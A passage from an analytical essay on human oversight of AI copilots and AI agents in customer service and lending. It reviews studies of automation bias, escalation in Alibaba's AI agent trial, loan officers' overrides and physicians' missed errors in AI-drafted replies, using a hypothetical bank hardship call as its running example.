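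Some invented numbers show how strong this incentive can be. Suppose the bank penalises both kinds of mistake equally. Its supervisors review every override, but they discover only one wrongful refusal in twenty. If q is the agent's estimate of the chance that the card is wrong, following it gives him a q × 0.05 chance of a penalty, and overriding it gives him a 1 − q chance. Overriding is safer for him only if

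0.05 × q > 1 − q, which means q > 1 ÷ 1.05, or about 95%.

An agent who is 90% sure that the card is wrong therefore protects himself by reading it out. If supervisors caught agents following a wrong card as often as they caught them overriding a correct one, an agent would need to be only 50% sure that the card was wrong before overriding it became the safer choice for him. The extra time an override takes would raise that threshold, and an agent's concern for the customer would lower it.

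Automated quality scoring can add to the imbalance. If the scoring software checks calls against the same outdated article that misled the copilot, it will mark down the agent who gives the right answer. Supervisors who set targets for adherence to the copilot's suggestions similarly penalise correct overrides along with mistaken ones. It is unclear how many employers set such targets.

*Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025) describes comparable incentives in German consumer lending. It draws on a round table with 13 experts and later interviews with 19 people, ten of whom worked for lenders. In the process it describes, a rule-based system gives each loan application a coloured light. Green means front-desk staff should generally approve the loan, and red means they should reject it. Yellow sends the application to a risk analyst, who can decide largely independently of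 the system.

The researchers conclude that staff who fear serious consequences for a single wrong decision may be less willing to depart from the recommendation. Their willingness also depends on whether colleagues can discuss the system's weaknesses openly and on what the lender rewards. An employee whose bonus depends on accurate forecasts may take fewer risks than one whose bonus depends on the total amount lent. Some staff also overestimated what the software could do, calling it AI when it only applied rules that management had set. People have less reason to challenge a simple rule if they think it is a sophisticated judgement.

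### Who carries the blame

Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, despite having had limited control over it. The term refers to the front of a car, which crumples to protect the driver. The operator similarly protects the technology's reputation by taking the blame.

Her main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, and the operators made it worse by shutting off the backup pumps. But the control room had no direct gauge of the water level they needed to know, and the tank they used to infer it stayed full throughout. The plant's managers had also ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe. Within two weeks, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error. Elish writes that the operators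 knew the system was malfunctioning but had too little information and authority to correct it.

Elish doesn't claim that every automated system treats its operators this way. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation-therapy machine gave patients massive overdoses, and the lawsuits and press coverage focused on the machine and its manufacturer. The technicians could not have seen that it had malfunctioned, and the accidents became public only after months of inquiries. Elish also writes about public perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, and leaves legal liability aside.

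A wrongful refusal will seldom reach the newspapers, so any blame is more likely to appear in a quality score or a meeting with a supervisor. Whether the service agent is blamed may depend on whether the bank emailed all its staff about the new exception on Monday. If it did, a manager can say the agent should have known. If only the policy team knew, the agent is in much the same position as the Therac-25 technicians.

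Green is more concerned with the organisations that gain from this arrangement. He argues that vendors and government agencies can praise an algorithm for outperforming people, then answer doubts about its safety by pointing to the person who reviews it. Austria's public employment service praised the objectivity and precision of an algorithm that informs decisions about help for job seekers. When critics objected, the service called the algorithm only a "second opinion". Detroit police wrongly arrested a man after a false match by a facial recognition system. The police chief blamed sloppy investigators, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. A company would be doing something similar if it advertised its copilot's accuracy while assuring regulators that people make all the decisions.

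Green concludes that if policymakers trust an algorithm only on condition that people override it often, the agency should improve the algorithm or stop using it. In the hardship case, the bank could correct the article once, on Monday, and protect every customer who calls that week. If it relies on its service agents to notice the error, each customer depends on what the agent who answers the phone remembers.

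Green also doesn't think that more overrides would solve the problem. He cites studies of American judges who often rejected an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant before trial, which inflated detention rates. The judges also tended to be harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. In his reading of the research, people both follow bad advice and reject good advice, and explanations of an algorithm's output can make them trust it more even when it is wrong.

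Much of this evidence concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will offend again, which a judge cannot look up. Overseeing a copilot is easier in principle because a service agent can look up the deferral rule, as long as the agent has access to the current rule and time to read it.

### When staff do override

Züger and colleagues also report cases that count against calling the human decision nominal. One banker described a home loan for parents on parental leave, which an employee processed manually because it did not fit the usual pattern. Another described a man who had accepted a severance payment ten months before his pension was due to start. The payment easily covered the gap, but the system would have treated him as having no income. A risk manager said that analysts sometimes approve loans despite a poor rating, or refuse them despite a good one.

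Departures did not always help the applicant. An adviser recalled colleagues turning down a business customer because the bank had once lost money in the same sector, although the adviser himself saw nothing wrong with the application.

These accounts come from the lending experts themselves, who have reason to emphasise the value of their expertise. The study doesn't report how often they overrode the system or how those loans turned out. A loan application also allows more time for thought than a phone call. Still, the examples show people using facts the software could not take in, within organisations that allowed them to do so.

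The study also shows how an organisation can separate knowledge of a customer from the authority to decide. The researchers list personal contact with the applicant as an influence only on front-desk advisers, and latitude to decide as an influence only on risk analysts. Advisers could start a manual process in unusual cases, but analysts had the broader mandate. If the bank in the hardship call divided the work this way, the service agent who heard about the customer's reduced hours would have to make sure the person who could grant the deferral knew about them.

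### Bad management or a human limit?

Defenders of copilots can accept most of these criticisms and argue that the problem is bad management. The service agent in the hardship call would do better with the current policy on his screen, a minute to read it and no penalty for a reasonable exception, none of which requires taking the decision away from him.

The history of call centres supports this reply. *Making call center jobs better* (Doellgast and O'Brady, 2020), a report for the CWA, describes a job already known for heavy electronic monitoring and tight schedules before the current generation of copilots. Workers have also changed such conditions. *Resistance in the Digital Workplace*, a history of American call-centre workers, describes how CWA members won limits on abusive surveillance and the pace of work, though it finds that automation restricted their bargaining power. Equitable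 Growth's *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (2026) surveyed 1,634 union members across many kinds of work and found that two-fifths reported contract provisions about such tools. In a CWA statement on its call-centre survey, Salaam notes that the harms were not associated with every type of AI tool.

But employers often buy a copilot to shorten calls. A bank that gives its service agents the saved time for checking loses part of what it paid for, so the time pressure on agents is unlikely to be accidental. Green adds that training can reduce automation bias but not eliminate it, and he leaves open how far better design could improve oversight. He also argues that even perfect reviewers would not fix some problems. If the bank's deferral policy were unfair, a service agent who caught every error in the copilot's account of it would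 still apply an unfair policy.

The rate at which agents miss errors does not settle the dispute if everyone in the study worked under the same pressure. A bank could compare the two explanations by randomly assigning some teams to work with access to the current policies, power to grant exceptions, equal scrutiny of accepted and rejected suggestions, and no handling-time target. The other teams would use the same copilot under the existing rules. Independent reviewers would judge which suggestions were wrong and correct any harmful answer before it affected a customer.

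If the over-reliance rate, a_w, fell sharply in the teams with better conditions while the correct-acceptance rate, a_r, stayed high, management would have been the main problem. If a_w stayed high even though those agents had time, information and little to fear, Bainbridge's account of human limits would look stronger. If both rates fell, the agents would have become more suspicious without becoming much better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones. That would be closer to the pattern Green describes.

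The trial would need to last for months, with errors no more common than in ordinary use, because Bainbridge expects attention to fade when a system has performed well for a long time. It would also need a group working without the copilot, to show how many service agents would have refused the hardship customer anyway because they remembered the old rule.

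## The case for AI that acts and people who step in

Supporters of AI agents can accept much of the sceptics' evidence and draw a different conclusion. If service agents pass on most of a copilot's mistakes, a bank pays for a person on every call and gets little protection. It could instead let an AI agent talk to customers and settle the standard cases, leaving the exceptions to service agents. The service agents would then have fewer cases, more time for each and a better reason to pay attention.

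One premise of this argument comes from Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. In his model, people have less reason to check an AI as it gets better, so a very good algorithm can produce worse joint results than a mediocre one. He tested the idea by hiring 181 professional recruiters to review résumés. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) reports that he found recruiters who trusted a high-performing AI too much were worse at screening applicants.

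Vendors have a commercial reason to favour AI agents. ASAPP's product page *Human-in-the-Loop Agent (HILA)* advertises that one person can support several phone conversations at once. A company can start by having a person approve each reply before the customer receives it. ASAPP says its software learns from these approvals, so the company can later "confidently move to less oversight".

### How a conversation reaches a person

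A company that uses an AI agent has to decide which conversations to give it and when a person should take over. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Alibaba makes these decisions on Taobao, where it had tested its drafting assistant a few months earlier. One of the researchers works for Alibaba.

The system first sends incoming chats about standardised problems, which Alibaba calls "AI-eligible", to the AI agent and the rest straight to service agents. The AI agent reads the order and earlier chats to work out what the customer wants, asks follow-up questions, and proposes a remedy from the company's standard operating procedures, which service agents must also follow.

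A service agent supervises each of these chats and can follow it on a separate screen while handling chats of his own. Since he can't read every message, two algorithms also monitor the chats. One looks for wording that suggests frustration or doubt, and the other for signs that the customer has moved on to a problem the AI agent can't handle. When either detects a risk, the system transfers the chat to the supervisor, a step known as escalation. He can also take over on his own initiative, and in both cases he finishes the chat himself.

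Other companies divide the work between AI and people by what is at stake. Kodif's *Human-in-the-Loop AI Customer Support*, a vendor's guide, gives example rules under which AI handles refunds up to a set amount, commonly about $200, and people handle larger refunds, fraud and compliance flags, policy exceptions and any customer who sounds frustrated.

Sorting works best when the relevant facts are visible at the start. The customer in the hardship call opens with what looks like a routine eligibility check, which a bank might well give to an AI agent. She qualifies under a policy exception, but nobody knows that until someone has asked about her income and found the current rule.

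### The Alibaba trial of August 2024

From 15 to 31 August 2024, Alibaba had 302 randomly chosen service agents supervise the AI agent alongside their other chats, while 345 others continued to handle every chat themselves. Both groups were gig workers whose pay depended mainly on the number of chats they resolved. The data cover 680,676 chats, including those from the two weeks before the trial, so Wang and colleagues could compare how each group changed. The system labelled AI-eligible chats in both groups, which let the researchers compare the AI agent's chats with similar ones that people handled.

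| | All chats | AI-eligible chats | Chats left to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of chats | 100% | 5.8% | 94.2% |
| Change in length | −3% | −15% | −2% |
| Change in retrials within seven days | none detected | none detected | none detected |
| Change in rating, out of 5 | none detected | −0.41 | +0.09 |

Chats became shorter, but customers whose chats went to the AI agent rated the service much lower. The retrial result for those chats is less reassuring than the table suggests. The estimated rise is 2.3 percentage points, with a margin of error that runs from a slight fall to a rise of about five points. When the researchers analysed the data by hour instead of by day, the estimated rise was 2.5 points, too large to put down to chance.

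The AI agent finished only 3,966 of its 11,507 chats alone, or about 34%. Service agents took over the rest, even though the system had classed all those chats as suitable for AI.

Wang and colleagues matched 11,069 of the AI agent's chats with similar chats handled entirely by people in the comparison group to see when a takeover helped. They measured chat length on a logarithmic scale and read the results as percentages, which is accurate only for small changes. The 64.6% reduction they report for chats without a takeover is about 48% when converted exactly, and the 40.8% increase for chats with frustrated customers is about 50%. The table gives the converted figures.

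| Who or what triggered the takeover | Share of matched chats | Length | Retrials | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm: problem beyond the AI agent's range | 44.1% | +21% | none detected | none detected |
| Algorithm: customer frustrated or doubtful | 8.6% | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.93 |
| Service agent's own initiative | 12.3% | +10% | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |
| No takeover | 35.0% | −48% | none detected | −0.86 |

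When the problem was technical, the service agent could usually fix it, although the chat took longer than if a person had handled it from the start. Customers who had become frustrated gave much lower ratings even after a person took over, and more of them came back with the same problem.

The frustrated customers were a small group, however. The chats that the AI agent finished alone account for roughly two-thirds of the overall fall in ratings, when each outcome is weighted by how common it was. The researchers suspect that customers disliked the AI agent's communication style, since retrials in these chats did not change. That is plausible, but a customer who gives up after a poor answer would also leave a low rating and no retrial.

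#### Taking over earlier

Escalations for frustration tended to come late in the chat, while technical escalations and the service agents' own interventions came earlier. Dividing the published averages suggests that the AI agent had about seven exchanges with a frustrated customer before a person took over, compared with about three when the problem was technical. The researchers conclude that companies should bring people in before a customer's mood deteriorates.

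Service agents also did somewhat less after these late takeovers, sending 8.9 messages on average, compared with about ten after the other kinds. Based on the transcripts, a language model rated 44% of the agents as proactive after late takeovers, compared with 57% after others. Wang and colleagues suggest that agents put in less effort because they thought the chat was beyond saving, and compare this to learned helplessness, in which people stop trying once they believe their actions make no difference. But an agent who joins a long conversation may also have fewer questions left to ask.

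The trial can't show how much earlier takeovers would help. Alibaba randomised which service agents worked with the AI agent, but the type of escalation depended on how each chat went. The researchers matched chats on features such as the topic and the mood of the customer's first message. Some customers who later lost patience with the AI agent would also have lost patience with a person, and the matched group mixes such customers with others who stayed calm. The service agents may also have stepped in when they thought they could still save the chat. A company could test the timing directly by randomly making its frustration detector more sensitive for some customers.

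#### The chats left to people

Customers whose chats went straight to a human agent gave slightly higher ratings when that person was also supervising the AI agent. Human agents who supervised the AI also switched away from these chats less often and spent about six fewer seconds on other chats during each one. These findings support the claim that AI agents free people to concentrate on harder cases.

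Six seconds is a small change, and pay is another possible explanation. According to Wang and colleagues, a quality bonus multiplied service agents' earnings from the chats left to people, while AI-eligible chats paid by volume, whoever handled them. Agents dividing their attention between the two had a reason to favour the chats whose quality affected their pay. A bank that wanted its staff to step in when AI conversations were failing would need to reward them for doing so.

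It would also have to decide who supervises the AI agent. A specialist team might notice trouble sooner, but its members would spend their days with customers the AI had already annoyed and might lose touch with ordinary cases. In *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle*, an article from Dartmouth's Tuck School of Business, co-author Lauren Xiaoyuan Lu says these specialists should have extra training, incentives and recognition. If the same people supervise the AI and handle ordinary cases, they keep their skills but may step in later.

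### Does a person improve on the AI alone?

Alibaba's trial had no group in which the AI agent worked without a supervisor, so it couldn't measure how much the supervisors added. Research on financial decisions addresses this more directly. The meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), mentioned earlier, found discouraging average results for people working with AI, but later studies help explain when it is worth involving a person.

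Yang and colleagues worked with a large German savings bank that was thinking of offering customers investments in personal loans. They trained a model on about a million past loans to predict which borrowers would default. In 2021, each of 27 advisers at the bank assessed ten loans, saw the model's risk rating for each, and then made a final recommendation on whether to invest.

The advisers' final recommendations differed from the model's in 30% of cases. On average, they were three percentage points less accurate than the model's, a gap small enough to be due to chance. The advisers had little opportunity to improve on the model, because they saw the same seven facts about each loan and never spoke to the borrower.

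In the second part of the experiment, 130 of the bank's customers decided whether to invest in ten loans, first alone and then with advice. Those who knew that a banker had worked with the AI followed the advice 15.5 percentage points more often than those who knew that it came from AI alone. For the four loans where both groups received identical advice, customers followed it 79% of the time when they knew a banker was involved and 68% of the time when they knew it came from AI alone. A third group received the banker's advice without knowing that AI was involved, and followed it about as often as the group that knew about both. A later online experiment suggested that the banker's involvement worked mainly by increasing emotional trust.

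The advice was right for seven of the ten loans, so following it paid off. Customers who knew a banker was involved ended up with about 45% more than those who thought the advice came from AI alone. Yang and colleagues warn that the same trust could hurt customers when the AI is unreliable. In the hardship call, the customer might question a mistaken refusal from a machine but accept it from a sympathetic service agent, even though the agent's involvement had not made the mistake less likely.

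*The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025), a separate study from the Alibaba trial, describes a field experiment on loan applications. Evaluators working with an algorithm made better decisions than either did alone. The researchers varied how much information the evaluators had and whether they could see the algorithm's reasons.

Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, an interview with co-author Tian Lu, explains where the improvement came from. The algorithm was already accurate, and following it was usually sensible. The evaluators helped by correcting a small number of its mistakes, particularly when its reasons seemed to contradict one another. Seeing the reasons didn't make them disagree much more often, but it helped them better judge when to disagree. Decisions got worse when evaluators overrode the algorithm too often. Overall, the collaboration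 reduced wrongful rejections without a significant increase in loans that went bad.

These evaluators at least had a clue to look for. In the hardship call, an outdated article would give the copilot a consistent reason to refuse the customer, so the human agent would have no such clue.

In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied loan officers who could gather new information themselves. At a small-business lender in China, an AI model makes a recommendation, and a loan officer then interviews the applicant online for about 30 minutes before deciding. The researchers compared the profits on loans approved in 2024 with estimates of what the lender would have earned by following the AI. On average, the officers increased profits, but the results varied widely.

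Officers added more value when they recorded information that was hard to put into a database, such as family support or the reason for an unusual cash flow. They added less when they shared a hometown with the borrower, when they had fallen behind colleagues in approving loans, during the busiest hours, and around national holidays. In July 2024 the lender began to count loan quality explicitly in officers' evaluations. This made their extra information more valuable and reduced the harm from personal ties and approval targets, but fatigue and distrust of the AI did more damage than before.

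Profit is the lender's measure of a good decision. It also covers only approved loans, so the figures leave out any applicant whom an officer wrongly turned down.

### Companies that changed course

Adoption surveys can make it seem that AI agents handle more customer service than they do. Wang and colleagues cite a survey of senior executives in which 35% said they had adopted AI agents by 2023 and another 44% planned to do so soon. The survey wasn't specific to customer service, and a company counts as an adopter however little work its AI agent completes. For example, Alibaba made its AI agent available to all its human service agents on 1 September 2024, the day after the trial ended, but less than a tenth of its chats were eligible for AI at the time.

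Some companies have gone further and let AI decide what to offer. *When AI Decides*, by Fang, Yuan and Zhang, describes an experiment with nearly a million customers of a large e-commerce platform. AI assessed the evidence for a refund, then offered some customers part of their money back and let them keep the product. Customers in the comparison group had to return the product to get a full refund.

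Veiga (2026), in *Customer service shifts toward agentic AI*, reports from an industry event that companies are focusing less on keeping calls short and customers away from staff, and more on whether they resolve the customer's problem. The speakers included contact-centre software vendors, so the event is better evidence of how the industry now presents AI agents than of how well they work.

At least two companies have brought people back. According to Tuck, the payments company Klarna replaced most of its customer service representatives with AI in 2024 to cut costs. It later scaled this back because the AI struggled with complex problems and nuanced conversations.

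The lender that Chen and colleagues studied relied on loan officers until 2020 and let AI decide every application from 2021 to mid-2023. It brought officers back partly because a new cap on interest rates stopped it from charging risky borrowers more. Growing competition had also led it to seek a broader range of clients, about whom the standard data revealed less. The lender kept its AI but now needed people to collect information that was unavailable to the model.

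The technology has also changed since these decisions. Lauren Xiaoyuan Lu told Tuck that the systems are improving, though she thinks companies are still far from fully automating customer service. Alibaba developed its AI agent in May 2024, and a current model would probably complete more of the same chats without human help. But if the model's search returned last week's deferral policy, it could still refuse the hardship customer, even if it explained the old rule more clearly.

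### When the customer doesn't know to complain

Suppose the bank gives the hardship call to an AI agent with safeguards like Alibaba's. It finds the outdated article and politely tells the customer that she doesn't qualify. She is disappointed but not angry, and she hasn't changed the subject, so she triggers neither the frustration detector nor the second detector. She thanks the AI agent and hangs up. The bank records a short conversation with no escalation and no retrial within seven days.

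Customers rated only 17% of chats in Alibaba's trial, but shoppers often have their own evidence of a mistake. In a sample chat that Wang and colleagues reproduce, a customer paid 653 but got only 598 back. The AI agent checked the refund and said there was no problem. A service agent then took over, found an unrefunded service fee and returned the rest. This customer could compare the refund with what she had paid, but the hardship customer has no such figure to check the answer against.

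For her, an AI agent may still be no worse than a copilot. With a copilot, a wrong suggestion gets through when the service agent accepts it, which happens at the over-reliance rate, a_w. With an AI agent, a wrong answer gets through unless someone catches and corrects it in time. If e is the share of wrong answers that people catch this way, and both systems are wrong equally often, the AI agent lets fewer of its mistakes through only if

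1 − e < a_w, which means e > 1 − a_w.

Team A in the earlier example accepted 90% of wrong suggestions, so an AI agent would do better than that team if its supervisors corrected more than 10% of its wrong answers. Team B accepted only 10%, so supervisors would have to correct more than 90% for the AI agent to do better. This comparison leaves out right suggestions that service agents reject. Wang and colleagues did not measure e. Alibaba designed its algorithms to detect frustration and unsuitable requests, not false statements, so e could be close to zero when a calm customer believes a wrong answer.

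A bank could improve those odds by checking a random sample of finished conversations against the current policy, including the ones that seemed to go well. If it found the mistake on Friday, it could search the AI agent's transcripts for everyone who had received the old rule since Monday and write to them all. With a copilot, it would have to work out call by call what each service agent had told the customer. This is an advantage of AI agents, provided the bank finds the error before the customers' next payments are due.

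The bank could also sort cases by outcome instead of topic. The AI agent could grant deferrals by itself but need a person's approval to refuse one. A mistaken deferral would mainly delay payment to the bank, while a mistaken refusal could leave the customer unable to pay. The loan experiment by Wang, Zhang and Lu offers some support for this, since human involvement reduced wrongful rejections. The hardship customer's case would then reach a service agent, but he would see the same "not eligible" as his colleague with the copilot. Unlike that colleague, he might not have heard the customer explain that her hours had been cut.

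## Do people catch a copilot's wrong suggestions?

The two hypothetical teams accepted 90% and 10% of wrong suggestions. A bank would want to know which team its own staff resemble, but it can't tell from its ordinary logs alone, because someone has to establish which suggestions were wrong. Researchers usually avoid this problem by planting the errors themselves.

### Doctors and draft replies

The closest test to a copilot in high-impact customer service comes from American primary care, where patients write to their doctors through a secure website and more than 100 health systems use a language model to help with the replies. Biro and colleagues asked 20 practising physicians to review 18 draft replies in a simulation, edit them as they saw fit and send them (*Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, 2025). Four of the drafts contained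 a significant error.

Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the four errors. One draft misnamed a medicine, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth attributed a child's symptoms of diabetic ketoacidosis, a potentially fatal complication of diabetes, to a stomach bug. Each error got past at least 13 of the 20 physicians, and 15 missed the ketoacidosis. Only one physician corrected all four. On average, the physicians missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal* summary, so a_w was about 67%.

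Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each faulty draft without changing a word. The over-reliance rate was higher, at least 65% for each error, because some physicians edited the draft but left the error in. At least one in five physicians did this with each draft. An employer that counted every edited draft as checked would have missed these errors.

Afterwards, 18 of the 20 physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, and 15 agreed that they were safe to use. Nineteen of the 20 had sent at least one faulty reply, so at least 14 of the 15 who considered the drafts safe had done so.

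The vaccination error closely resembles the hardship card because both repeat outdated advice. In the two medical emergencies, by contrast, the patient's own message contained the warning signs, much as the customer's account of her reduced hours contained the fact that made her eligible. Most of the physicians had the information they needed to catch the error and sent the draft anyway.

Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians' attention slipped because most of the drafts were fine. This is possible, but 18 messages gave their attention little time to fade, and more than one draft in five was faulty. If the explanation is right, physicians might miss even more of the errors when a tool makes fewer of them. On the other hand, no patient could be harmed in the simulation, so the physicians had less reason to read closely than they would at work.

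The sample is also very small. If 13 of 20 people miss an error, the 95% confidence interval for the true miss rate runs from about 41% to 85%. Every physician worked from drafts, so the study didn't measure how many would have given the old vaccination advice from memory.

### Errors that need a rule to spot

A much larger experiment, reported in *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), helps to explain which errors get through. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an overview of research on AI risks, cites it as evidence that people correct an AI less often when correcting takes extra effort. The 2,784 participants, recruited online in the United States, each saw ten tables of greenhouse-gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure "according to the AI", and participants had to say whether it was correct.

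The researchers chose the figures themselves instead of using an AI. The first three figures were all correct for half of the participants and all wrong for the other half. Everyone then saw the same seven figures, four wrong and three correct, and the researchers based their main measures on those.

| What was wrong with the figure | Participants who caught it | Implied a_w |
|---|---|---|
| A slip such as two swapped digits | 82% | 18% |
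| The right kind of figure from the wrong year or category | about 77% | about 23% |
| A figure that broke the rules for what counts | 31% | 69% |

Participants could find a swapped digit by comparing the figure with the table. To find the last kind of error, they had to apply the counting rules, and most accepted the wrong figure even though the rules were printed at the bottom of every screen. This is discouraging for a bank that hopes to solve its problem by showing the deferral policy underneath the card. The service agent needs to see both the policy and how it applies to this customer.

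Lack of knowledge also kept most participants from accepting a correct figure. Confirming it required knowing two different methods of counting emissions from purchased electricity, and only 21% accepted it. People who don't understand a rule are bad at judging suggestions that depend on it, whether those suggestions are right or wrong.

Making corrections take more effort had a smaller effect than the International AI Safety Report's one-sentence summary might suggest. Half of the participants had to type in the correct value whenever they rejected a figure. They accepted more wrong figures but rejected fewer right ones, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%. Beck and colleagues describe the result as a weak tendency. It still matters where a wrong refusal does more harm than a needless correction. A bank creates the same imbalance in effort if it requires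 agents to give a written reason for overriding a card but not for following it.

Participants' attitudes to AI made more difference. About 1,200 of them had answered questions about AI a week earlier. Those who liked AI missed more errors, while the sceptics rejected more correct figures but were more accurate overall. That advantage is partly due to the test, in which four of the seven figures were wrong, so someone who rejected everything would have scored 57%. With a copilot that is right 19 times in 20, the sceptics' needless rejections would lower their accuracy much more.

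Two other results are surprising. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants didn't help, although it was only 75 pence. Participants also didn't become noticeably more watchful after three wrong figures in a row, which suggests that a few early mistakes may not put people on their guard. Like Biro and colleagues, Beck and colleagues had no comparison group working without suggestions.

### Low use of drafts in hospitals

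In hospital records, by contrast, staff seem to ignore most of what the software writes. In a large New York health system, 75 health professionals used only 19.4% of AI drafts, according to *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025). The study covered more than 55,000 messages over ten months. Staff could start from the draft or write their own reply, according to NYU's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*. Better instructions to the model raised use from 12% to 20%.

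Other American hospitals report similarly low use. Among the 23 studies that Hu, Guo and colleagues (2025) reviewed in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*, English and colleagues found that staff used 12% of drafts. In a pilot by Afshar and colleagues, use was 17.5%, rising to 35.8% in a later period that also included nurses. Clinicians in that pilot sent only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing. At Stanford, Garcia, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages*, recorded average use of 20%. Use was higher at a hospital outside the English-speaking world, where clinicians started from the draft in 58% of cases (*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*).

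Part of the gap between 2.6% and the simulation's 35–45% comes from a difference in the task. Biro and colleagues asked physicians to review and edit drafts, while hospital staff could close the draft and start over. Staff may also have used the drafts mainly for easy messages, where errors are rarer.

These figures measure adherence, not over-reliance, and a clinician can discard a draft for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. In New York, physicians favoured shorter drafts and support staff more empathetic ones. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) compared drafts from three small language models with replies by clinicians who had time to write good ones. Without special preparation, the models' drafts covered about a quarter of what the clinicians wrote, and only 7% of the drafted content matched anything in the clinicians' replies. The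 models were particularly poor at asking the patient for more information. In the hardship call, too, the most useful thing a copilot could suggest is to ask whether the customer's income has fallen.

So staff may throw away four drafts in five and still send the dangerous ones. In a study by Chen and colleagues, included in Hu and colleagues' review, radiation oncologists judged that about 7% of drafts for 100 invented cancer patients carried a risk of severe harm or death. If the same share of drafts were dangerous in a hospital that used a fifth of its drafts, that fifth could include all of the dangerous ones or none.

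Time records are no more conclusive. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) found that physicians with access to drafts spent longer reading and no less time replying. They may have been checking the drafts carefully, but they also had more text to read.

### Alerts, risk scores and mammograms

Older research on other kinds of decision support shows that people can both accept wrong advice and ignore correct advice. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) describes a trial on Copenhagen's emergency medical line. Software analyzed each call and generated a warning when it detected a possible cardiac arrest. The warning was randomly either shown on the screen of the dispatcher, usually a nurse, or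 hidden.

The researchers analysed 654 calls in which the patient had suffered a cardiac arrest. Dispatchers recognised 93.1% of the arrests when they saw the warning and 90.5% when they didn't, a difference small enough to be due to chance, and they were no faster with the warning. In 22 calls they saw the warning and still missed the arrest. They had some reason to doubt it, since only 17.8% of the software's warnings were right. A bank's service agents could likewise learn to doubt a compliance prompt that appears on every call but seldom applies.

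Blomberg and colleagues left false alarms out of their main analysis, so the trial shows how dispatchers treated correct warnings but can't be used to estimate a_w. The software's accuracy was also a poor guide to the result. Across all calls, the software detected 85.0% of arrests and the dispatchers 77.5%, yet showing dispatchers its warnings made no clear difference. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*, a later review, still says such systems have "clear potential" and cites a retrospective analysis of 108,607 Copenhagen calls. That analysis can't show how dispatchers respond to a live warning.

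The most encouraging evidence comes from another phone line, in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide whether a report of child abuse or neglect needs an investigation. From August 2016, software showed them a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from county records. A technical fault fed the software some wrong data, often zeros in place of the recorded values, so some of the scores workers saw were wrong. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used this fault to study how the workers responded to real errors.

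The workers followed the recommendation less often when the score was wrong, even for the highest scores, where they needed a supervisor's approval to close a case without an investigation. They couldn't see the correct score, but they could judge the risk themselves from their conversation with the caller and the family's records. Some had presumably screened calls before the software arrived.

Most of the incorrect scores were close to the correct ones. De-Arteaga and colleagues define an error as a departure from the score the software should have shown, so a correctly calculated score that misstates a child's risk would not count. But their finding, unlike those from Biro's and Beck's experiments, comes from trained staff making real decisions about real families.

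Whether people catch an error may also depend on its direction. De-Arteaga and colleagues mention research on judges in Maryland, who sometimes received sentencing recommendations that contained human errors. For violent offences, the judges were more likely to follow recommendations that were mistakenly lenient and tended to discount those that were mistakenly harsh. A sympathetic service agent might likewise question a wrongful refusal more readily than a wrongful approval, but this shouldn't be relied on.

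Experiments with radiologists are less reassuring. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
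|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These results put a_w at most at about 80% for the inexperienced radiologists and 55% for the most experienced. The true rates could be lower, because a radiologist might reject the suggestion and then choose a different wrong rating. Sánchez warns that the errors were far more common than in clinical practice and that no patient's treatment depended on the answers. Experienced radiologists did much better, but they were still sometimes misled.

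Wrong advice may mislead even trained people. Sánchez also describes a trial in which 44 physicians consulted a language model after completing a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received deliberately wrong advice in three of six cases reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered advice. Every physician had taken the course, so we can't tell from the trial whether it reduced the harm. In another experiment, wrong advice did about as much harm when physicians believed it came from a human expert. A bank that replaced its copilot with a helpline to the policy team could therefore expect staff to accept some of that team's mistakes too.

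### From over-reliance to wrong answers

How many wrong answers customers receive depends on a_w, how often the copilot is wrong, and how well agents do without it, so a high a_w does not by itself mean that customers receive many. Let e be the share of suggestions that are wrong, which is 1 − p in the earlier adherence formula, and let h be the share of cases that an agent gets wrong when working alone.

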